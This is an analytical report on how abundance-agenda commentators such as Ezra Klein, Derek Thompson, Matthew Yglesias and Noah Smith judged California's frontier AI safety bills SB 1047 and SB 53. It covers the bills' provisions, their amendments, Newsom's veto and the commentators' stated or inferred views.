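# How abundance commentators judged California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

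## The two bills, the abundance argument, and whose reactions count

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, a narrower bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

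Wiener is also one of the state's leading pro-housing legislators, and he has spent much of his career cutting back the reviews and hearings that hold up construction. In that work he has been an ally of the abundance writers, who argue that rich democracies build too little because procedure lets too many people delay or block projects. His AI bills are therefore a fair test of whether these writers see new duties for AI companies as the kind of paperwork they object to in housing.

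### What abundance writers object to

Derek Thompson, then a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, called for what he named an "abundance agenda" in *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems* (2022). Ezra Klein had been making a similar case in his *New York Times* column. Their book, *Abundance* (2025), made the label common.

Abundance commentators claim that the United States is short of homes, clean power and public transport largely because it has made them hard to build. The laws responsible were often passed for good reasons. In the decades after the Second World War, governments built highways through city neighbourhoods and let factories pollute rivers. Reformers responded by giving citizens the right to be notified of projects, comment on them, have them officially studied and challenge them in court. Half a century later, anyone who dislikes an apartment block or a solar farm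 can use the same rights against it. The standard example is the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a 1970 law that requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them and lets opponents sue over the study. Another common example is California's high-speed railway, which has yet to carry a passenger although voters approved bonds for it in 2008.

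Delay costs money, but these writers complain at least as much that the rules measure procedure rather than results. An agency can comply with the law by completing a flawless study and building nothing, yet break it by skipping a step on a project it builds quickly. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that liberal lawyers treat procedure as the source of a government's legitimacy, when citizens mostly judge a government by what it delivers. Klein added in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (2023) that each extra condition on a public project, such as a child-care plan or a preference for small contractors, is easy to defend alone, but together they can make the project fail.

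Abundance writers want government to hire more skilled officials and trust them to decide, so theirs is not a case for small government. Klein and Thompson admire Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 federal programme that paid companies to develop Covid vaccines and promised to buy doses before anyone knew they would work. They also praise Pennsylvania's repair of a collapsed section of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, which reopened in twelve days in 2023 after the governor suspended the ordinary rules. In both cases officials had the money, authority and expertise to get something done, and the public could see whether they had succeeded.

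So the abundance argument does not determine what its adherents should think of an AI safety law. A writer who cares most about delay will ask whether the law adds steps to building a product, and who can use those steps to stop it. Someone more worried about state capacity might welcome a law that gives officials knowledge they lack. AI also differs from housing, because nearly everyone agrees that California needs more homes, while part of the dispute over SB 1047 was whether some AI models would be too dangerous to release at all.

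### What SB 1047 would have required

The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also become a covered developer by fine-tuning (further training) someone else's finished model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation.

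SB 1047 targeted "critical harm", for which it set a high threshold. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

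SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, its plan for preventing critical harm. The protocol had to describe what tests the developer would run, when it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have published a redacted copy and given the Attorney General the full one on request.

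Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Each year afterwards, they would have had to review the protocol, undergo an independent audit starting in 2026, and produce a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

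An abundance writer could reasonably object to that much paperwork. But the bill differed in two ways from the kind of regulation Klein and Thompson attack. First, developers would not have needed a permit. They would have written their own protocol, run their own tests and released the model when they judged it ready. Second, a company could have filed every document on time and still lost in court. The bill imposed a duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and it banned release where such a risk existed. A court weighing whether a developer had taken care would have looked at the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers, but the bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

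The bill's force came from its liability provisions. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. Developers could not have used contracts to shift this liability to their customers.

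Under the bill, a developer could not have stopped employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, and warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill.

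The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, industry and several kinds of safety expert, to approve the agency's regulations. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, once the legislature funded it. On paper, CalCompute is the part of the bill closest to the abundance argument, since it was meant to make scarce computing power more plentiful.

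Accounts of the Assembly vote on SB 1047 differ. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the day, gave the tally as 41 to 9, but the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), has 48 to 16 on 28 August. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat house, so the lower figure was probably the count when the bill cleared, before other members added their votes. Buffy Wicks, who has written several of the state's main laws to speed up housing, voted for the bill. The Senate had passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on 29 August. Opposition had grown even though the amendments had made the bill milder.

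### What changed in August 2024

The legislature amended SB 1047 repeatedly between March and August, so the date of a verdict on it matters. Several of the best-known verdicts are about earlier versions of the bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a version that would create a state entity, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the development of powerful models. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the original design as a system for certifying that models complied with the rules. Amendments in June focused the bill on very large models and clarified who was liable for modified versions. They also addressed a concern among open-source developers, who cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The Assembly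 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis, called the June version's requirements "not onerous", though much of the industry disagreed.

The largest changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists them:

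- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The Government Operations Agency and the Board of Frontier Models took on the work that remained.
- Criminal penalties for perjury went. Executives who made false statements to the state about safety would face civil consequences instead.
- Developers now owed "reasonable care" where they had previously owed "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Critics had read the older phrase as something close to a guarantee. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and courts apply it every day.
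- The $10 million line for fine-tuning came in, so that a start-up adapting an open model on a smaller budget would not take on a developer's duties.
- The Attorney General lost much of the power to seek penalties before any harm had happened. Under the final text penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, though the Attorney General could still ask a court for an order.

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the changes as refinements to a bill that had been light-touch from the start. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill, so his description may favor it. Removing the division and the perjury clause was more than a refinement. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the changes followed suggestions from the AI developer Anthropic,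 which then gave the bill cautious approval.

The loss of the division matters most to the abundance writers. An agency with a staff, a budget and a stream of certifications to review tends to acquire new procedures, and in May 2024 opponents could point to such an agency in the bill's text. By September they could point only to the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the board's guidance on preventing risks would not be mandatory. The board's audit regulations would have been binding, so there was still some reason to worry about procedural growth, but much less than in May.

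### Newsom's veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons that have little in common with the abundance complaint. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system without considering where a system was used, or whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

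Newsom opened his SB 1047 veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. But he did not complain about paperwork, waiting times or lawsuits. On one point his reasoning leans towards wider regulation, since a law that followed it would have to cover small models in risky settings. He also said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

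Newsom's call for adaptability is the weakest part of his case. SB 1047 already required the Government Operations Agency to revise the computing threshold every year from 2027. But he was right on the narrower point that the agency could not drop computing power and cost as the test altogether.

After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the report at length. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of earlier technologies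 such as search engines. It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also warned against relying on any single threshold, and asked for a way to change both what a threshold measures and its numerical value.

The report centred on transparency. The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state's first task is to make that knowledge public. An abundance writer could accept this quite easily, because the proposal would make the government better informed before it tries anything harder.

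### What SB 53 requires

Wiener built SB 53 on the working group's report. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million threshold for training cost. Instead, it reserves the heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report serious incidents and publish a short notice for each release, with details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

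A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. In the framework, the company explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside evaluators and how it guards unreleased models against theft. It must also address risks from models it uses internally. If the developer changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also produce a transparency report for each new model, summarising the risk assessments, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

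SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they find an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on such risks from reprisal if they take their concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities. It does not cover contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected.

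SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability rule. It sets no general duty of reasonable care, does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and creates no claim for damages if such a model does harm. A developer breaks the law by failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements, or departing from its own framework. The bill does not require developers to have a shutdown capability or undergo an independent audit.

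Much of this restraint came late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments made up to 5 September 2025 had removed audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They had also removed the Attorney General's power to change who falls under the law. The Department of Technology can now only recommend such changes to the legislature. Opinions on SB 53 from the spring and summer of 2025 therefore concern a tougher bill, as do early opinions on SB 1047. By the time of the hearing, Anthropic supported SB 53, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments.

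The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 votes in favour in the Assembly, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate accepted the final text by 29 to 8 on 13 September. When Newsom signed the bill, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described a law that would build public trust while letting innovation continue. His signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, also justified the law on the grounds that Congress had produced no comprehensive framework and California could supply a model for other states.

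Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, large developers have had to keep a framework public. It is harder to tell how well the incident reporting system works, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymised summary until 2027.

SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, yet its form is closer to what Bagley and Klein dislike, because it makes companies produce documents and judges them largely by whether they did so. The committee's analysis states that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. SB 1047 required more documents but also addressed the result. SB 53 does better on delay. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the law need not hold up a launch. A writer who objects to regulation by paperwork could therefore rank the two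 bills differently from one who objects to obstruction, and both could claim to be consistent with the abundance argument.

### Who counts as an abundance commentator

Abundance commentators here are columnists, newsletter writers and podcasters who argue for the abundance agenda under that name, or whose main public causes are the same: more housing, energy, infrastructure and science, with fewer procedural obstacles and a more capable state. The second criterion is necessary because few people used the label for themselves in 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that year, six months before Klein and Thompson's book appeared.

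Klein and Thompson clearly count as abundance commentators. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, and Noah Smith, who writes about economics in *Noahpinion*, count almost as clearly. Both argued for more building and faster growth well before Klein and Thompson published *Abundance*, and both have since written in favour of abundance by name.

Kelsey Piper, who covered SB 1047 for Vox and later joined *The Argument*, a liberal magazine founded in 2025, is less clearly an abundance commentator. She shares many of the movement's causes, but she was writing about the dangers of AI long before the movement had a name, and that work may have shaped her view of an AI bill more than any theory of procedure did.

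Dean Ball and Zvi Mowshowitz are abundance writers only in a loose sense. Ball is an AI policy analyst sympathetic to technological progress, and he worked at the free-market Mercatus Center while the legislature debated SB 1047. Mowshowitz writes mostly about AI, but he also founded Balsa Research, a small non-profit that campaigns on housing and shipping restrictions. Both followed SB 1047 closely and wrote about its text in detail, so they are valuable sources on the arguments. They are weaker evidence of what abundance writers in general believed, because each would have had a position on the bill even if the abundance movement had never existed.

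The Abundance Institute, a think tank in Utah, comes from a free-market tradition rather than Klein and Thompson's liberal one. It also has a policy programme, so its statements are lobbying positions as well as opinions. Wiener's support for the bills does not count as a reaction, because he wrote them.

Some of these people appear to have said nothing about one bill or the other. In those cases, the report lists "no statement found" with the archive and the dates of the search. This means only that the search found nothing in that archive, not that the writer was indifferent. The writer may have discussed the bill on a podcast that has no transcript or in a social media post that was later deleted. He or she may also have been busy with the presidential campaign, which was under way between the Assembly vote on SB 1047 and its veto and was the main subject for most political columnists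 that autumn.

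## Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson

Klein and Thompson wrote the abundance movement's best-known book, but neither is known to have said whether California should adopt SB 1047 or SB 53. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Klein discussed AI in two long interviews without naming either bill. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded the first, Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), on 7 March 2025. The second appeared on The Last Invention, a podcast series about AI, on 19 December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025) is a transcript of it.

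Klein's own columns and podcast are a far larger archive, and one remark there could change this finding. The most likely place to find one is his interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. It came out on 15 October 2025, about two weeks after the signing. In the exchange that The Last Invention later replayed, Klein asks Yudkowsky why he thinks catastrophe is so likely. He was asking as the host, and the question doesn't show what he thought of the law.

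A search for Thompson's name together with SB 1047 turned up nothing, but this is only weak evidence that he never commented on the bill. He has published a great deal in his newsletter, in *The Atlantic* and on his podcast, *Plain English*, and may have discussed it somewhere. It is unclear whether he commented on SB 53. Without a verdict from either man, the best guide to their views is what each has said about governing AI in general.

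### What Klein wanted in 2023

In 2023, before either bill existed, Klein gave an interview on AI policy to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. Elon Musk and other prominent figures in technology had recently called for a pause of at least six months in developing the most powerful systems. Klein thought that simply demanding a slowdown would fail politically. He preferred requiring companies to meet a set standard before releasing a product, and he accepted that this would slow them down.

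Klein's main example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a model arrives at its output. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had included explainability in his framework for AI legislation even though people had told him it might be impossible. Klein wanted it too, and thought supporters could win a political fight for a requirement so strict that no leading system would meet it. He admitted that this example might be too difficult, but said easier requirements could work the same way.

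This is a surprising position for someone who was about to publish a book against rules that stop people building things. Klein defended the delay by arguing that developers would use the time to make their models better, and could release them once they had succeeded.

Klein also wanted to place more liability on the companies that build the underlying models. American law had largely excused social media companies from responsibility for what their users posted. He thought AI should follow the older rules for consumer products, under which a manufacturer is liable if its microwave explodes, but not if someone hits another person with it. He said it would be "crazy" to hold OpenAI or Google liable for everything people did with their models. A developer would be liable for harm it could reasonably have predicted, tested for or prevented, and courts would work out over time what was reasonable.

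A company in that position would want to show a court that it had tested its models thoroughly. It would also have to worry about internal emails showing that managers released a model to beat a competitor after staff warned that it was not ready. Klein did not believe that the models of 2023 could really help someone build a biological weapon. If they could, he said, releasing them would be negligent, because developers knew that users could get around the safeguards.

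Klein was more doubtful when Wiblin asked about independent audits before release. He liked the principle, but he had talked to some of the auditors and was far from convinced that they understood the models well enough. The problem would get worse if models improved quickly or kept learning after release. He worried about "audit-washing", in which a developer cites a completed audit as proof of safety when the audit has proved very little.

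He had gone back and forth on government licences for training large models. Licences made sense to him if AI was a dangerous weapon. If it was mainly a consumer technology, a long approval process would favour Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had the lawyers and lobbyists to get through it, and would keep smaller companies out. Both doubts are close to the abundance complaint about procedure. A company can complete the process without making anything safer, and the burden is heaviest for newcomers.

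Klein was much more enthusiastic about what the government could do itself. He wanted national institutions with perhaps 300 excellent AI experts, paid enough to compete with industry, who could advise, regulate and audit. He suggested that they might even build models for public purposes. He also backed heavy public spending on AI research, a good part of it on safety and interpretability, and proposed billion-dollar prizes for systems that solved scientific problems. Chatbots had an obvious route to profit, while AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had earned the company little directly, and Klein thought the government should correct that imbalance.

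### How his demands compare with the two bills

SB 1047 fits Klein's 2023 account well, though any comparison is inference because he was talking mostly about Congress and wasn't discussing a specific bill. The bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models is the kind of condition he had in mind. Its duty of reasonable care is even closer to his idea of liability. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol, much as Klein imagined a court examining the developer's tests.

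The bill was narrower than what Klein proposed. It set a standard only for mass casualties and comparable disasters, and did not require models to be explainable or generally reliable. It also relied on the Attorney General to sue over harm a model caused, whereas Klein's comparison with faulty microwaves suggests that injured people would sue as well.

SB 53 fits much less well, because it has neither a safety standard for release nor a liability rule. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. SB 53 might still serve Klein's purpose indirectly. If someone sued a developer under ordinary negligence law, its competitors' published frameworks could help the court decide what a reasonable company does.

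Klein's doubts about audits are a reason to prefer SB 53, which requires none, to SB 1047, which would have required one every year. Those doubts matter less if the auditor only checks whether a developer did what it promised, since that takes less understanding of the model than judging whether the model is safe. His worry about licences hardly applies, because neither bill required a licence.

The August 2024 amendments brought SB 1047 closer to the liability rule Klein had described by switching to "reasonable care", but they also removed the Frontier Model Division, the part of the bill closest to the expert body he wanted. Klein also wanted public investment, and SB 1047 kept CalCompute, a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists such a cluster among the provisions of SB 53 as well.

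If Klein still held his 2023 views when the legislature voted, he probably preferred SB 1047 to SB 53 and regretted the loss of the division. This is only a guess. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he often talked about what Congress might pass rather than what it ought to pass, so some of his preferences may have been tactical. He said little about state law beyond remarking that people could influence AI in "some state capitals", and he might have disliked California making rules for a national industry. A column in which he called SB 1047's protocols empty paperwork, or welcomed SB 53 because it left out liability, would refute the guess.

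### Klein on AI regulation since *Abundance*

*Abundance* opens with a scene set in 2050, when AI has helped to reduce poverty and shorten the working week. 48 Hills' *The hot new book 'Abundance' is just more neoliberal tech bro porn* (2025), a hostile review on a San Francisco news site, uses the scene to accuse Klein and Thompson of wanting to get rid of regulations. But the sentence about the working week gives part of the credit to labour rights and economic reforms, which fits poorly with that accusation. The scene is also poor evidence about safety law, since hoping that AI might help workers does not commit the book to any particular rules for developers.

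Klein told Cowen that abundance was "not just a relentless expansion of supply" and that it did not replace liberals' other aims. He also distinguished between restrictions that people want, such as limits on building near their homes, and procedures that pile up through drift. His example of drift was a public toilet in San Francisco, estimated to cost $1.7 million because of many agencies, comment periods and contracting rules, a combination nobody had asked for. A safety law that legislators debate and pass for a stated purpose is not a product of drift, at least when it is new. Klein could still oppose such a law, as he does many popular housing restrictions.

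In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Klein how the federal government should prepare for AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) and suggested laying people off. Klein talked about bottlenecks. He said that if AI produces many more promising drugs, researchers will need more animals and human volunteers to test them on, and parts of the government may have to expand. He wanted agencies to be able to hire, fire and reorganise more easily. Klein did not mention SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed five months earlier, but that means little because the question was about how the government runs itself.

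Andy Mills, the host of The Last Invention, came closer to the charge that abundance means deregulating AI when he told Klein in December 2025 that the leaders of AI companies also promise abundance and argue that too many rules would delay it. Klein agreed that there was "absolutely a tension", but he thought these leaders misunderstood why societies go short of things. He said Americans already know that more transmission lines would help move clean energy, but they still don't build them. *Abundance* is about that kind of obstacle, and Klein had never heard a good explanation of how AI would remove it.

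Some readers of the book do apply it to AI law. AI Frontiers' *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* describes a near future in which lawmakers could add procedural safeguards to satisfy one group after another, until their AI laws and programmes fail. The argument draws on Klein and Thompson's but is not their own, and Klein's answer to Mills suggests he would not accept it as a case against regulation in general.

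Klein draws a similar lesson from nuclear power. The investor Marc Andreessen cites its history as a warning against regulating AI, and Klein agrees that governments have regulated nuclear energy far too heavily. But in StationLM's transcript, he blames this on frightening accidents such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. He expects Andreessen's hands-off approach to be the quickest way to get AI shut down, because people do not calmly weigh the pros and cons after a disaster.

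This abundance argument for regulating early could support either California bill. In 2023 Klein had predicted that Congress would legislate only after an AI system had caused a death, a major scam or a failure of critical infrastructure. California's legislature passed both bills without waiting for such an event. But someone who thought SB 1047 was too strict could cite the same nuclear history against it, and Klein did not say how strict an early law should be.

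He also seems friendlier to SB 53 in the December interview than he did in 2023. The policies he listed first included oversight and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), so that society would know what the labs were building and whether they could resist espionage. SB 53 makes large developers disclose much of this. Klein said there had "not been that much legislating" on the subject, and he did not mention that California had just passed a law on it.

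He also criticized Republican attempts to stop states from regulating AI, which he thought contradicted the party's talk of federalism, so he is less likely to object to SB 53 merely because it is a state law. He might still think it addresses the wrong problem first. He told Mills that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with nearer ones, and he wanted strict limits, with age checks, on the AI companions that children can use. Neither bill was about AI companions. But he also listed terrorists and rogue states among the dangers, and both bills were partly about stopping them from using AI to build weapons.

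### What can be inferred about Thompson

Thompson's clearest dated statement on governing AI comes from March 2026 and concerns the federal government. After contract talks with Anthropic broke down, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term it normally reserves for Chinese firms suspected of spying. In the notes to his podcast episode of 9 March, The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), Thompson counted himself among the liberals who found the label jarring. His guest, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, called the decision a nearly tyrannical attack on private property. Klein had interviewed Ball about the same dispute a few days earlier, in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026).

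Thompson was objecting to officials who punished one company after a disagreement over a contract, and it is hard to infer his view of either California bill from that. SB 1047 and SB 53 set published rules for every developer above a threshold. Someone with his worry could welcome such rules because they leave officials less room to single out a company. He could equally conclude, after watching one administration abuse its powers, that governments should have fewer powers over AI companies.

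Klein told Cowen that Thompson wrote the chapter of *Abundance* about Operation Warp Speed and described the government's role as that of a "bottleneck detective", looking for whatever might hold up the vaccines, down to the supply of vials. That approach might lead Thompson to favour CalCompute, but his praise for the vaccine programme does not show what he thinks an AI company should have to prove before it releases a model. A direct statement from him about SB 1047's liability rule would be better evidence than the podcast or the book.

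## Matthew Yglesias and Noah Smith

Yglesias's and Smith's views on the two bills are as unclear as Klein's and Thompson's. By early October 2026, two searches for a verdict from Yglesias on SB 1047 and one for a verdict from Smith had found nothing. The searches did not cover SB 53, so the lack of a known verdict on that bill is not evidence that either man was silent about it. They also left out Yglesias's newspaper columns, his articles in *The Argument*, his social media posts and anything he has written about Wiener's housing bills, where he might well have mentioned the AI bills too. For Smith, they left out the posts on AI risk in *Noahpinion*.

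Both men discussed AI safety in the last days of August 2024, while the legislature was finishing its work on SB 1047. Yglesias wrote an essay about the people on each side of the argument. Smith interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose suggestions had just reshaped the bill.

### Yglesias on "doomers" and "normalizers"

Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, complained about dividing people into AI "doomers" and AI optimists. The essay appeared on 22 August, a week after the amendments and six days before the Assembly vote. He wrote that few people who worry about AI safety claim that humanity is doomed, and he compared them with people who want the state to regulate power companies. Unregulated electricity generation would cause intolerable pollution and many deaths, yet nobody calls supporters of regulation "electricity doomers". He thought a powerful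 technology can ruin us only if we press ahead without any care.

Yglesias's choice of electricity as an example is revealing because the abundance movement often complains about the rules that hold up solar farms and transmission lines. He shares that complaint but still takes it for granted that someone must regulate power stations, so he evidently does not object to safety rules as such. But the comparison is little help in judging SB 1047 in particular. Power plant regulation includes both limits on results, such as emissions caps, and procedural requirements, such as reviews that delay construction for years. Yglesias did not say which of these a good AI law would resemble.

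He then argued that the people most worried about AI often expect the most from it, while most people on the other side are not really optimists. They doubt that AI will ever become superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some expect a bubble to burst. Others like the technology industry and hope to make money from AI, but see it as one more product cycle. Yglesias called this camp "normalizers" because its members bring to AI the opinions they already held about crypto or social media. One normalizer worries about racial bias and another about monopoly, while a third thinks the press is unfair to founders.

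thezvi, in *AI #78*, called this view of the debate important and mostly accurate. Mowshowitz, who writes under that name, supported SB 1047, and the argument flatters his side. The reactions to the August amendments that he collected in the same issue fit it only in part. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, liked the changes but was not convinced that California needed such a bill, and Mowshowitz put this down to doubts about the risks. That is what Yglesias would predict. Gary Marcus is a harder case. He is a cognitive scientist known for doubting that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and yet he backed the bill, even after amendments that he said had broken his heart. Someone can think AI companies are overrating their products and still want a law against releasing them carelessly.

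If Yglesias is even roughly right, a writer's expectations about AI may predict their verdict on SB 1047 better than their views on permits and paperwork. He seems to sympathize with people who take superintelligence seriously, which would make him more open to some kind of safety law, though not necessarily to SB 1047. After the passage on normalizers, he quotes Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes it is in such a race may hesitate to slow its own companies, or may want one national policy. OpenAI argued against SB 1047 that same month because, it said, AI mattered too much to national security and competitiveness for a state to regulate it.

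The free opening of Yglesias's essay mentions neither Wiener nor SB 1047, and the rest is for paying subscribers only. An essay on the AI debate published that week could easily have discussed the bill later on, so the opening is no evidence that he ignored it.

### Amodei's case on Smith's podcast

Econ 102's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024) came out on 29 August, the day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes to SB 1047. Smith hosts the podcast with Erik Torenberg, an investor. They talked with Amodei for about an hour, mostly about the economics of AI companies, competition with China and the effect of AI on jobs, and spent a little under five minutes on the bill near the end.

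The fullest written account of those five minutes is Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, a machine-generated summary that often leaves unclear who is speaking. It introduces Amodei as an economist and seems to attribute some of his opinions to "Eric". Its account of Amodei's remarks is still fairly reliable, because most of it matches two letters that Anthropic sent to Sacramento that summer, but there is no similar way to check what the hosts said.

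Amodei began by saying that Anthropic could offer an informed analysis without joining either camp, because it tested its own models and ran its own safety processes. This description is a little generous, since SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic and the company had lobbied for changes to it.

Amodei's main worry about the original bill was that it allowed enforcement before any harm had happened. He thought the science was too young for this. Researchers were still working out how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so rules based on 2024's tests might do little for safety. A company could spend months passing tests that its own staff no longer believed in.

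Anthropic had already made this case to the legislature. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Hank Dempsey, who led its state and local policy work, wrote on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, the housing legislator who later voted for the bill. Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model" and cut requirements it considered burdensome or counterproductive.

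On the podcast, Amodei described two ways to make companies test for safety. The government could choose the tests and require every company to run them, or each company could write its own safety plan and be held responsible if the plan failed. He preferred the second because companies would then compete to prevent catastrophes. The final text of SB 1047 would have encouraged this competition, since a developer whose plan was noticeably less thorough than its rivals' would have struggled to defend itself in court after a disaster.

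This is close to the abundance argument, although Amodei did not present it that way. He wanted the law to judge AI companies by whether they prevented disasters. He agreed with Klein on liability, but not on the fixed standard Klein wanted companies to meet before release. Amodei's argument implies that nobody yet knew enough to write such a standard well.

He acknowledged that some people thought the amended bill did too little. Marcus, one of them, objected in remarks quoted by thezvi that the state could use the new version only after something terrible had happened. Companies might gamble that nothing would go wrong, and if something did, their lawyers could drag out the case for years. Mowshowitz added that after a large enough catastrophe, the company might no longer exist, or there might be nobody left to sue it.

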